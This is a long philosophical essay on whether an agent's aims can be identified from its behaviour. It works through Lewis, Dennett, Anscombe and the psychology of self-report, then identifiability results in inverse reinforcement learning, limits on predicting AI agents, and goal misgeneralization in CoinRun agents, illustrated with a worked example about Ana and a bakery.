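Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, avoids some of this difficulty by allowing for a person's history. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including those about his past and the inside of his head, and asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. According to Lewis's Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, so that his behaviour has the highest expected value of the alternatives. According to his principle of charity, we should attribute to Karl the beliefs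 we would have formed from his evidence, including mistaken ones, and desires that come from basic values like ours. Lewis applies the requirement about desires loosely, since Karl's upbringing may have taught him to like raw eel.

These principles could settle why Ana went out on the holiday. If she had read the notice on the bakery door the evening before, it would be less reasonable to suppose that she had forgotten. But her history could fit both ends equally well. If she has never eaten bread except in the baker's company, we might say that she values bread and sees the baker as the way to get it, or that she values company and sees buying bread as an excuse. Lewis says that "where determination by *P* leaves off, there indeterminacy begins", with *P* standing for all the physical facts. If those facts do not determine which of the two ends she has, there is no fact about which is hers.

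In a postscript, Lewis (1983) admitted that he had stated the problem "in an unduly individualistic way", since Karl is not the only creature of his kind. An interpreter can therefore also use evidence about other people. If an inner state typically makes people look for food, the interpreter has some reason to call it hunger in Karl, even if it makes Karl do something odd.

Daniel Dennett relies more directly on prediction. In *True Believers* (1981), he describes a strategy he calls the *intentional stance*. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. In his view, anything whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict in this way really has the beliefs and desires that make the predictions work.

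Dennett thinks that the simplest systems have the least definite ends. A thermostat's mechanism could equally well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if we connected it to different equipment, so nothing about the mechanism makes its end a *temperature*. As we give a system more senses and more things to do, fewer interpretations fit. But Dennett argues in *Real Patterns* (1991) that two interpretations could still attribute different beliefs, and even make different predictions, yet do about equally well overall. He denies that any deeper fact would make one of them right. If interpreting Ana as wanting bread predicted wrongly on some mornings, and interpreting her as wanting company predicted wrongly equally often on others, he would have to say that neither interpretation was simply correct.

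### Every system has a goal, if we are not fussy

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, turn Dennett's idea into mathematics. They assume that a theorist knows a system's entire policy, that is, how likely it would be to do each thing after any sequence of inputs. He then imagines an environment for it. The environment responds to the system's actions and also gives a signal, which the system may be unable to detect, whenever the system succeeds. They call this a *teleo-environment*. A policy π is *optimal* for a teleo-environment ε if, for every alternative policy π′,

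Pr(success at least once | π, ε) ≥ Pr(success at least once | π′, ε)

If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, the theorist may treat the system as having the corresponding goal and believing that it is in such an environment, even though the real environment may be quite different.

McGregor and colleagues show that every system qualifies. Some of the interpretations are trivial. For example, if success is certain whatever the system does, every policy is optimal. A stricter requirement is that a policy be the *only* optimal one for some teleo-environment, so that anyone who knew the goal and the beliefs could work out the behaviour. Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that all deterministic policies, those that leave nothing to chance, meet this requirement and that no others do.

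A policy that chooses at random can never be the only optimal one. Suppose a machine tosses a coin to decide whether to go left or right, and no machine could do better. Its chance of success is the average of the chances it would have by always going left and by always going right. Neither of these can be higher than the average, so both must equal it, and always going left is also optimal. Any deterministic policy, however, is the only optimal one in an environment where the slightest departure from it makes success impossible. Even a stone pursues a goal in this sense if the environment is one where success requires lying still.

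This is a problem for anyone who hopes to identify agents by checking whether their behaviour is the best way to achieve something. But it doesn't follow that the stone wants to lie still in any interesting sense. We had to know what the stone would do in every situation to construct its teleo-environment, so attributing the goal to it gives us no new predictions. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such attributions would often be useful, and they say one limitation of their framework is that it can't be used to decide which permissible interpretation is better. We could exclude many of the silly interpretations by requiring useful predictions, as Dennett does, or evidence that the creature could have had, as Bennett does.

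The framework also gives a less obvious reason not to read beliefs directly from behaviour. Suppose Ruth posts a job application and then sends a second copy. She acts exactly as she would if she believed the first was lost. She may think the first copy very probably arrived, but if it did, the second makes no difference, so she can ignore that possibility when deciding what to do. McGregor and colleagues prove that we can always interpret an optimal system as updating its beliefs as though it had not yet succeeded. An observer who didn't know that Ruth needed only one copy to arrive might conclude that she distrusted the post.

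If a system has limited abilities, random behaviour can also be the single best way to achieve a goal. In a simple version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver must take the second of two identical exits but cannot remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he leaves too early, and if he never does, he misses both. If he turns off with probability *q* at each exit, he succeeds with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is highest, at one in four, when *q* is one half. So an observer who knew about the driver's memory limit could explain his coin-tossing by his goal, but one who assumed he had a perfect memory could not.

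### The state inside

According to realists, what Ana wants depends on an inner state that causes her behaviour. Her behaviour is evidence of that state, as a fever is evidence of an infection, but two people could behave alike and be in different states. Block defends a similar view about intelligence. His best-known example is a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and replies by looking up the next line. It might talk exactly as an intelligent person would, but Block thinks it would be no more intelligent than a jukebox.

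A realist can imagine a man who marries a rich woman for her money and hides this perfectly. An interpretationist can reply that his end would normally show in some situation, for instance if the money became his and he no longer needed her. For the example to work, the realist has to suppose that the man would still act like a loving husband then, and in every other situation. But then it is doubtful that he is after the money. The realist could say that he has an overwhelming desire to *seem* loving, which is not love. I think most people would agree that the two differ, particularly if he feels nothing when she is ill.

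The interpretationist can then ask what makes an inner state a desire for money or for bread, since nobody could tell from a pattern of firing neurons alone. Functionalists answer that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states. But Block (2007) reports in *What Is Functionalism?* that D. M. Armstrong, a functionalist, held that we have to introduce the concepts of purpose and belief together or not at all. So if we opened Ana's head and called one state a desire and another a belief, we could still ask whether a different pair of labels would fit equally well.

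Realists are right that evidence about inner states can decide between ends when behaviour does not. Suppose one of Ana's inner states changes whenever she sees the baker in the street and another changes whenever she smells a loaf. If we saw which of them guided her to the baker's home, we might learn what she expected to find there, even if her walk fitted both explanations. Lewis could accept this, because he counts everything in Karl's head among the physical facts. Realists still disagree with him if they think there could be a fact about Ana's end even when her behaviour, history and inner workings all fit two interpretations equally well. They would then need to say what that fact consists in.

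### Asking why

We could ask Ana why she went instead of examining her brain. Lewis expected that what people are disposed to say would normally reflect their beliefs, but he admitted he did not quite see how to state a similar principle for desires.

In *Intention*, Anscombe gives the question "Why?" a much larger role. She says that intentional actions are those to which the question applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. A person can reject the question by saying that she did not know she was doing the action, or that it was involuntary. Answering "For no particular reason" does not reject the question, because it still applies even when there is no reason to give.

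Anscombe imagines a man moving his arm up and down. We ask why, and he says that he is pumping. He is pumping to fill the water supply of a house, and he is filling it to poison the people who live there, the leaders of a murderous state, because somebody has contaminated the source. She holds that this is one action with four descriptions:

moving his arm → operating the pump → replenishing the water supply → poisoning the inhabitants

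Each description gives a means to the next, and the last gives the intention with which he does all the rest. Other descriptions are just as true but have no place in this order. For instance, his arm may be casting an odd shadow on the rocks behind him, and if we asked why he was casting it, he might say he hadn't noticed.

Suppose another man pumps the same water and knows about the poison, but says that he is only doing his usual job and wants his pay. His movements and their results are the same, but poisoning the inhabitants is not his end. Anscombe thinks we can reject his answer if pumping is not his usual job, or if he does something extra that only helps the poisoning. But if the circumstances fit either end, we may have only his word for which one he has.

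People can also explain behaviour by an end it never reaches. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Thompson observes that people often explain one action by a larger one under way, as when a cook chops nuts because she is making a salad. She can truthfully say "I was making a salad" even if a telephone call interrupted her and she never produced one.

Anscombe thinks there are limits to what a person can intelligibly say she wants. If somebody says he wants a saucer of mud, we ask what for. If he says he just wants it, we ask what is desirable about it. He might answer that it is a symbol of something, or that he wants to have something of his own. If he can say nothing of the kind, Anscombe thinks we do not yet understand him as wanting it. Even if we saw him fetch some mud, we might think he was acting from a compulsion. Her demand resembles the principle of charity,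 because both require us to find ends that make sense to us. Her demand would not help us with Ana, though, since it is easy to say what is desirable about bread and company.

### Reasons people do not know they have

Anscombe held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. But psychologists have evidence that people are often wrong about *why* they do things. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected much of it in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, they asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

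Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold both at once. When they were stuck, he walked past and set one cord swinging, apparently by accident. Many soon tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, but when Maier asked how they had thought of the solution, most did not mention the hint. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes that produce their choices. When asked to explain a choice, people give an explanation that seems plausible, and outsiders who only hear about the situation tend to give the same one.

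Other psychologists disputed this. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) pointed out that the experimenters could see what had influenced people because they compared groups given different treatments, whereas each participant knew only one. They also complained that the theory was hard to refute, because a correct report could always count as a lucky guess. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of a report depends on what people are asked and when. People who think aloud while solving a problem can report what they are attending to, but people who explain themselves later may have to guess if they are asked about something they never attended to.

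Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) doubt that even the shoppers were wrong about their reasons. The shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right and switched to each new pair unless it seemed worse than the last. They would then often have chosen a pair on the right, even though they were judging only quality.

More importantly, the shoppers knew they were trying to pick the best stockings. If they were mistaken, it was about what had influenced their choice. Maier's participants also knew they were trying to tie the cords together, even if they did not know how they had found a way to do it. Nisbett and Wilson themselves allow that people generally know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans.

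So Ana's answer is probably better evidence of what she set out to get than of why she came to want it. We should ask her as she leaves the house, before she has anything to explain. Even then, she may say "bread" because she is embarrassed to admit she wants company, or has not admitted it to herself. If she finds no bread but meets the baker and comes home delighted, we have some reason to doubt her answer, though she may have wanted only bread and been pleasantly surprised.

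## How much can be inferred from watching an agent in varied circumstances?

An observer can also watch where Ana goes when circumstances change, whatever she says. We can use some invented numbers to work out how much he should infer from what she does when one bakery is closed, and how much the result depends on his assumptions.

Suppose that Ana wants either bread or the baker's company. Whichever she wants is worth 10 to her, and the other is worth 0. It costs her 2 to walk to the bakery, 4 to walk to the supermarket or the baker's home, and nothing to stay in. The baker goes home at ten, so on a working day she can find the baker in either place. The utility of each option is its worth minus its cost:

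| | Bakery | Supermarket | Baker's home | Staying in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, and she wants bread | 8 | 6 | −4 | 0 |
| Open, and she wants company | 8 | −4 | 6 | 0 |
| Closed, and she wants bread | −2 | 6 | −4 | 0 |
| Closed, and she wants company | −2 | −4 | 6 | 0 |

Ana usually picks a good option, though not always the best one. The probability that she picks an option is proportional to exp(0.5 × utility). If she wants bread and the bakery is open, she therefore goes there with probability

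e⁴ / (e⁴ + e³ + e⁻² + e⁰) = 54.6 / 75.8 = 0.72

If she wants company, the supermarket and the baker's home swap places in the sum, but the total is the same, so the probability is again 0.72. Her visits to the open bakery are equally likely on both hypotheses, so the observer learns nothing from them. When the bakery is open, he can learn something only if she goes somewhere else.

When the bakery is closed, she goes to the supermarket with probability 0.93 if she wants bread and 0.006 if she wants company. One trip to the supermarket therefore favours bread by a factor of e⁵, or about 148 to 1. An observer who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be more than 99 per cent sure that she wants bread.

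### What the observer assumed

Now suppose that Ana wants company and believes that the baker has taken a job at the supermarket. She then values a trip to the supermarket at 6 and a trip to the baker's home at −4, the same values as if she wanted bread. She goes to the supermarket with probability 0.93 on either hypothesis, so the ratio returns to 1 to 1. This is the trade-off between belief and desire that worried Geach and Chisholm.

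This belief matters even if the observer thinks it unlikely. If he thinks there is one chance in a hundred that she would have it if she wanted company, her trip favours bread by only 60 to 1. If he thinks there is one chance in twenty, the ratio falls to 18 to 1, and no number of further trips can raise it above 20 to 1 as long as she might keep the belief. She would probably drop the belief once she had looked round the supermarket and found no baker, so a second trip would be much better evidence that she wanted bread.

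The result also depends on how reliably Ana picks the better option. If we replace 0.5 with 0.1 in the rule, she chooses more haphazardly, and the same trip favours bread by less than 3 to 1.

### Why one environment is not enough

So far Ana has made a single choice with an immediate result. Most pursuits take several steps, and an agent may do something unpleasant now because of what it leads to. Computer scientists describe such an agent's *environment* by listing the states it can be in, the actions it can take, and the probability that each action will take it from one state to another. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action, and the agent tries to maximise the total, usually with rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the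 observer knows the environment and the policy and tries to work out the reward function.

Stuart Russell pointed out in 1998 that this problem has no unique solution. Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish the reasons in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If every state has the same reward, all policies are equally good, so any behaviour fits an agent who is indifferent to everything. The observer has to rule this out by assumption. The observer also cannot tell a reward function from one that adds the same amount to every state's reward or multiplies every reward by the same positive number. This ambiguity is harmless because the two functions always favour the same choices.

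The more serious difficulty is that agents with different ends may do the same thing in a given environment. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square, X. It may care only about X. But it may also get a smaller reward from another square, Y, and pass through Y whenever a shortest path to X allows it. We can find out by moving the walls. In one layout the agent shows that it values Y, and in another it goes to Y when X is at least eleven steps away and Y at most four. From this we learn roughly how much it values one compared with the other. Closing the bakery let us compare bread and company in the same way.

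There is a subtler kind of ambiguity in pursuits that take several steps. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, recall a theorem that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999. Take any reward function *R* and give each state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*). The new reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ by action *a* is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

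*R* and *R*′ have the same optimal policies in every environment. Suppose that γ is 0.9, Φ is 5 at the bakery, and Φ is 0 everywhere else. Arriving at the bakery then gives Ana an extra reward of 4.5. Leaving one step later reduces her reward by 5, which is worth 4.5 after discounting, so the two cancel. If she stays longer, she loses 0.5 for each step she stays, and the discounted total is still zero. An observer therefore cannot distinguish a woman who loves arriving at the bakery and hates leaving it, in just these proportions, from a woman who doesn't mind either.

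This technique is called *reward shaping*, and engineers can use it to reward a learning machine for intermediate steps without changing what it ought to do. It also means that even an observer who knows someone's behaviour perfectly may not be able to tell which parts of a pursuit she enjoys. She may bake because she likes kneading or because she likes having the loaf, and as long as kneading always leads to a loaf, her behaviour may be the same.

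### An experimenter who can build any maze

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely choose the environments can identify an agent's reward function, except for its scale and an added constant. They assume that rewards depend only on the state and that the agent always behaves optimally.

First, the experimenter finds the best and worst states by a knockout competition. He pairs up the states and builds an environment in which the agent can stay in its current state or move to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which it prefers. One experiment can test all the pairs at once and eliminate half the candidates.

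He then measures every other state against the best and the worst. In each state, the agent can stay for ever or take a gamble that sends it to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If it prefers the gamble, he raises α in the next experiment, and if it prefers to stay, he lowers α. When it no longer matters to the agent, the state's value is

R(s) = α R(worst) + (1 − α) R(best)

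This is Ramsey's method of bets, except that nobody has to explain the bets to the agent. With *d* states and a permitted error of ε, the number of experiments needed is of order log(*d*/ε). For a thousand states and an error of one hundredth of the range, it takes ten experiments to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and seven to measure the rest.

The number is small because each experiment is so informative. The experimenter sees what the agent would do in every state, and the agent has to understand each new environment perfectly. If it overrated a gamble, the experimenter would misjudge its desires. Amin and Singh agree that nobody could control an agent's surroundings so completely. They also consider an experimenter who can only put up walls in a ten-by-ten maze, in which one square is worth 10 to the agent, five are worth 1 and the rest nothing. They tried many methods that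 used a single maze, and even with the best of them, the largest error about any square averaged more than 5. They recommend choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and prove that, with somewhat more experiments, this does nearly as well as the best possible plan.

### Two environments and some mistakes

Cao and colleagues need far fewer environments because they use more information from each. Their agent, like Ana, chooses with probabilities proportional to exp(value/λ), where Ana's λ is 2. They derive this rule by assuming that the agent values some variety in its choices as well as reward.

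An agent who always chose the best option would show us only which option was best. An agent who sometimes chooses the others also shows us *how much* worse they are, because it chooses a slightly worse option often and a much worse one rarely. If we watched Ana on many closed mornings and saw her go to the supermarket 93 per cent of the time and to the baker's home 0.6 per cent of the time, we could calculate

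2 × ln(0.93 / 0.006) ≈ 10

The two walks cost the same, so bread must be worth about 10 more to her than company.

When her choices also affect the future, we can recover only the total value of each choice, which combines its immediate reward with whatever she expects to follow. Cao and colleagues prove that for a given policy and any function *v*, there is exactly one reward function that makes the policy optimal and makes *v*(*s*) the value of being in state *s*:

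R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

Here π is the policy, *T* gives the probability of reaching each next state *s*′, and the sum runs over the next states. The observer may pick any *v*. With four states and three actions in each, for example, there are twelve unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only eight independent numbers and leaves four rewards undetermined.

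Observing the agent in a second environment can supply the missing information. Cao and colleagues show that if the same reward function governs choices in both environments, and the environments differ enough, the observed policies determine that function up to a constant. Observing two agents in one environment is also often enough if they discount the future at different rates.

This is possible, even though reward shaping leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment, because Cao and colleagues let the reward depend on the agent's state and action but not on where the action leads. Ana's extra 4.5 for arriving at the bakery would have to be a reward for *setting out* for it. If roadworks then sent her to the park instead, she would still get the 4.5, without the later penalty for leaving the bakery. She would set out more often than a woman who was indifferent to arriving and leaving,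 and the observer could tell them apart. So the theorem depends on an assumption about what an agent can want.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "differ enough" into a condition that one can check. Let there be *n* states, let *I* be the identity matrix, and let *T*¹ₐ and *T*²ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities for action *a* in the two environments. We write the row

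( I − γ₁T¹ₐ  I − γ₂T²ₐ )

for every action and stack the rows. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2*n* − 1, which means that the equations leave just one quantity free. If the two environments are identical, the right half of the matrix repeats the left, the rank is at most *n*, and the second environment adds nothing. But the difference can be quite small. On a grid of 100 squares, Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward by watching one agent whose steps went astray 40 per cent of the time and another whose steps went astray 20 per cent of the time.

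The equations can also show that two people do not share an end. Cao and colleagues state that a reward function that fits both agents is either unique, apart from a constant, or does not exist. If none exists, the agents cannot both be following the assumed rule with the same rewards. This would not refute Aquinas, because a banker and a monk who both want fulfilment but look for it in different things would get rewards from different states, and so would count as having different ends.

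### Liking the sunshine

Rolland and colleagues also prove that some rewards remain unidentifiable however many agents we watch. This happens whenever part of the environment, such as the weather, changes independently of what agents do and of everything else in the environment. We may be able to learn from Ana's conduct whether she would rather walk to the bakery in sunshine than in rain. But if she also likes sunny days whatever she is doing, she gets the same extra reward from all her options, so it doesn't affect what she chooses.

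The Weather Watchers, who want sunshine and cannot act, are the extreme case. The theorem applies to ordinary agents too, since most of us have some desires about things we cannot influence. To identify a person's desire for sunshine from her choices, we would need an environment in which she could influence the weather. Otherwise we have to rely on what she says and feels.

Such gaps may not matter if we only want to predict what someone will do. Rolland and colleagues put agents on a grid where wind pushed them off course. Observing four agents under different wind patterns did not identify the reward, and observing more agents did not help. Yet a new agent trained on the inferred reward behaved correctly under wind patterns the researchers had not used before. Prediction can still fail if rewards that fit the observed behaviour equally well lead to different behaviour in the new environment.

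Another remedy is to assume more about the end, so that the observer already knows what the agent might care about and only has to infer how much. In a model of a firm whose productivity fluctuates on its own, two environments were not enough to identify an arbitrary reward function. They were enough once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the firm's sales, existing capital and new investment.

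### Wanting bread or being bad at avoiding it

All these results assume that the observer knows how an agent gets from its ends to its actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what he could infer without knowing this. They call whatever turns a reward function into a policy a *planner*. A planner can be rational, biased or perverse. The observer sees only the policy, and needs to find a planner *p* and a reward function *R* such that

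p(R) = π

Any reward function will do, because there is always a planner that would turn it into the observed policy, if only one that produces that policy whatever the reward. More environments do not help, since the observer may already know what the agent would do in every situation. Here are four ways to explain why Ana goes to the supermarket when the bakery is closed, all of which we could extend to everything else she does:

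| What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Bread | She usually picks what will get her what she wants |
| To do whatever she in fact does at each moment | She always picks what she wants most at that moment |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed rule that takes no account of her wants |
| To avoid bread | She usually picks what will get her the opposite of what she wants |

In the last row, we reversed both the utilities and the rule for choosing. The two changes cancel because exp(0.5 × *u*) = exp(−0.5 × (−*u*)).

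Most people would say that the first explanation is simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function. Such a program can also produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines can then turn the policy into the explanation in the second row or the one in the third. So in any reasonable programming language, these odd explanations are at most slightly longer than the shortest one. Reversing the signs also takes only a few lines, so the first and last explanations are about equally simple.

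Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that the explanation we would find sensible is much more complicated than the odd ones, because it would have to describe human biases in detail. For example, people will pay different amounts for the same goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. For a simple creature, though, the sensible explanation might be about as short as the others. Armstrong and Mindermann have proved only that simplicity will not separate an end from its opposite, provided that the language can reverse the signs with little added length.

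It matters which of several explanations is right, even if they always predict the same behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the same paper by one of the two, contrasts desires with physics on this point. If two physical theories make the same predictions, we can use either. But someone who wants to do Ana a favour has to decide whether to bring her a loaf or take one away. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if he bases his decision on behaviour alone, he may do at least half as badly as possible.

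They conclude that an observer needs what they call *normative assumptions*, about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and cannot get these from observation. People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. Davidson's and Lewis's principles of charity are assumptions of this kind.

If we make the modest assumption that Ana's choices follow the rule we gave her, and that the number in it is positive, we rule out the woman who tries to avoid bread and keeps failing. We can then say that Ana wants bread more than company, although we cannot say how much she wants it without knowing that the number is 0.5. The last row is also hard to take seriously as a description of a person, who would presumably notice that she kept coming home with bread. Evidence that she had noticed would have to come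 from her feelings or from inside her head, because Armstrong and Mindermann count everything she does, including complaining, as part of the policy.

### What the doctor's assistant has not seen

Even if we know what an agent wants, and that it is good at getting it, we may be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation, because we do not know what it expects to happen there. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much we can still predict.

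Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and aims to cure as many patients as possible. It has learned exactly how patients respond. Forty per cent of patients have blood pressure at level 1, and treatment A cures all of them, while treatment B cures half. The other 60 per cent have blood pressure at level 2, and each treatment cures a third of them. A hospital then wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that puts everyone's blood pressure at level 1. Which treatment will the system prefer?

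Treatment A looks like the obvious answer, but the system's experience does not settle it. The 60 per cent may differ from the others in diet or fitness as well as blood pressure, and the system has never seen such people at level 1. Bellot and colleagues describe two models of the world that fit its experience equally well:

| | Cured by A at level 1 | Cured by B at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| If the system has the first model | 80% | 20% |
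| If the system has the second model | 40% | 80% |

A system with the first model would choose A and one with the second would choose B, even though their behaviour so far would have been identical.

We can set limits to the disagreement. Patients already at level 1 whom A would cure make up 40 per cent of all patients, and those whom B would cure make up 20 per cent, so A leads by 20 points in this group. Among the remaining patients, A could do anything from 60 points worse than B to 60 points better. The system may therefore believe that A is overall anywhere from 40 points worse than B to 80 points better.

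Theorem 1 generalises this calculation to any intervention that fixes some variables at known values. When the system has no other information about the patient, the theorem says that we can rule out treatment B if and only if some alternative A satisfies

P(cured and at level 1, given A) − [P(cured and at level 1, given B) + P(not at level 1, given B)] > 0

The formula compares A's worst possible result with B's best. Here it gives 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4, so we cannot rule out that the system would choose B. If the success rates were the same but more than two thirds of the patients had already been at level 1, the result would be positive and we could rule it out. We can predict more when the new situation is less unusual.

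Bellot and colleagues also show that the limits become tighter if the system has learned in several environments. But if we know only that something about blood pressure will be different, and not what, past behaviour rules out nothing. Some of the system's beliefs also never show in its choices. For example, we can't tell from its behaviour whether it expects a treatment to help a patient as much as it would if she belonged to a different social group.

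These limits assume that the observer knows what the system is pursuing, which he may not. If it is pursuing something other than good health, such as good test results, he needs to know how closely the two go together in its experience. If the connection is close enough, he can still set limits, though wider ones, but if he knows nothing about the connection, he can't predict anything.

### Running an errand

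We can infer a good deal about what an agent expects if it is competent at many different tasks. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that pursues whatever goal we give it, including goals with several steps. They prove that if it does nearly as well as possible at enough of these goals, its choices alone are enough for us to recover the probabilities that govern its environment.

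The method is to set the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two ways. Suppose we want to know how likely a stiff door is to open when a robot pushes it. We tell the robot to push the door a hundred times, and to bet beforehand on whether it will open more than thirty times. We then repeat the task with forty, fifty and so on. If the robot is good at such tasks, we can estimate how often the door opens from the number at which the robot changes its bet.

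If the true probability of some result is *P*, the agent can handle goals of up to *n* steps, and its chance of success is never less than (1 − δ) times the best possible, then the error in our estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 when the agent can handle goals of about a hundred steps, and 0.02 when it can handle a thousand. We can learn nothing in this way from an agent whose goals all concern the next moment, because Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices depending on the probabilities.

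They also tested the method on agents in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The estimates were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem covers only environments that the agent can fully observe. It also lets us infer facts about the actual world, which a competent agent must have learned to some extent, but not directly what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues say we can recover the agent's own model, including its mistakes, if we assume instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible *according to that model*.

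None of this identifies an end, because the observer supplied the ends. Richens and colleagues describe goal, policy and environment as a triangle in which any two can be used to work out the third. Planning uses a goal and an environment to find a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and an environment to look for the goal, and their own method uses a policy and a goal to find the environment.

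But it can help indirectly. The observer did not know where Ana thought the baker was, so he could ask her to take the baker a message. If she sets off for the supermarket, she probably believes that the baker works there, and he can learn nothing from her own trips there about whether she wants bread or company. If she takes the message to the baker's home, the mistaken belief no longer explains those trips well, and the odds in favour of bread go back up towards 148 to 1.

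This works only if Ana is trying to deliver the message. She might go to the supermarket first because she needs bread, and call on the baker afterwards. The observer has to assume something about what she wants to interpret her errand, though it may be easier to tell whether she is doing him a favour than why she goes out every morning.

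## Can the aims of artificial agents be identified from what they do?

Researchers can rebuild an artificial agent's surroundings as often as they like, whereas nobody can close Ana's bakery repeatedly. They also know what they rewarded the agent for, so we might expect them to know what it aims at.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case where this expectation fails. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent seeking the coin would have behaved just like one trying to go right. When they put the coin in random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. It still dodged the enemies,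 so it had not simply stopped working.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often. A later paper named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59 per cent of the levels where it had been moved. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent would collect the coin in passing, got it in 55.5 per cent. The trained agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters, rather than an interest in coins, could account for the difference.

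The agent might still have been heading for the wall rather than just going right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran on through it every time. The agent had two parts, an *actor* that chose its moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward was coming and helped to train the actor. The critic's estimate hardly depended on whether there was a coin, and it was typically highest just before the wall, a place the actor ran past. If desires are dispositions to act, we should judge by the actor and say that the agent wanted to go right. Schroeder, who ties desire to reward-based learning, might instead judge what the agent wanted by the critic.

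The agent could learn the wrong aim because the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also went for coins elsewhere.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the agent pursued something that had only been a means, as Mill's miser pursues money he will never spend. It got a reward for each chest it opened, and it needed a key for each one. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest.

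### An agent or a device?

Perhaps the CoinRun agent had no aim at all and only followed a rule, such as moving right and jumping when something was in the way. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a way to choose between these two kinds of explanation. A *device* responds to what it has just sensed and done according to a rule. An *agent* has a goal and usually takes the best step towards it, with some rate of error. The observer considers many rules and many goals, and works out how probable the behaviour would be, on average, under each kind of explanation. If he thought the two kinds equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives

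P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [ P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device) ]

Averaging penalises a kind of explanation that could have fitted almost any behaviour, because most of its versions would have led to different behaviour from that observed.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device could sense which of six kinds of cell was in front of it and remember which of four kinds of move it had made last. This makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there were 4²⁴ possible rules, or about 280 trillion. There were only four goals, one for each balloon.

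| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The triangle's clumsy trip to the blue balloon was better evidence of a goal than its perfect trip to the magenta one. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so the triangle was unlikely to get there by following a simple rule.

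The result depends on which goals the observer considers. When the triangle followed the walls, the device explanation won easily. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say the triangle wanted to avoid walls, but this was not among the four goals. In another run, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon, then turned towards another. The device explanation won again, until the researchers allowed agents to change their goals along the way.

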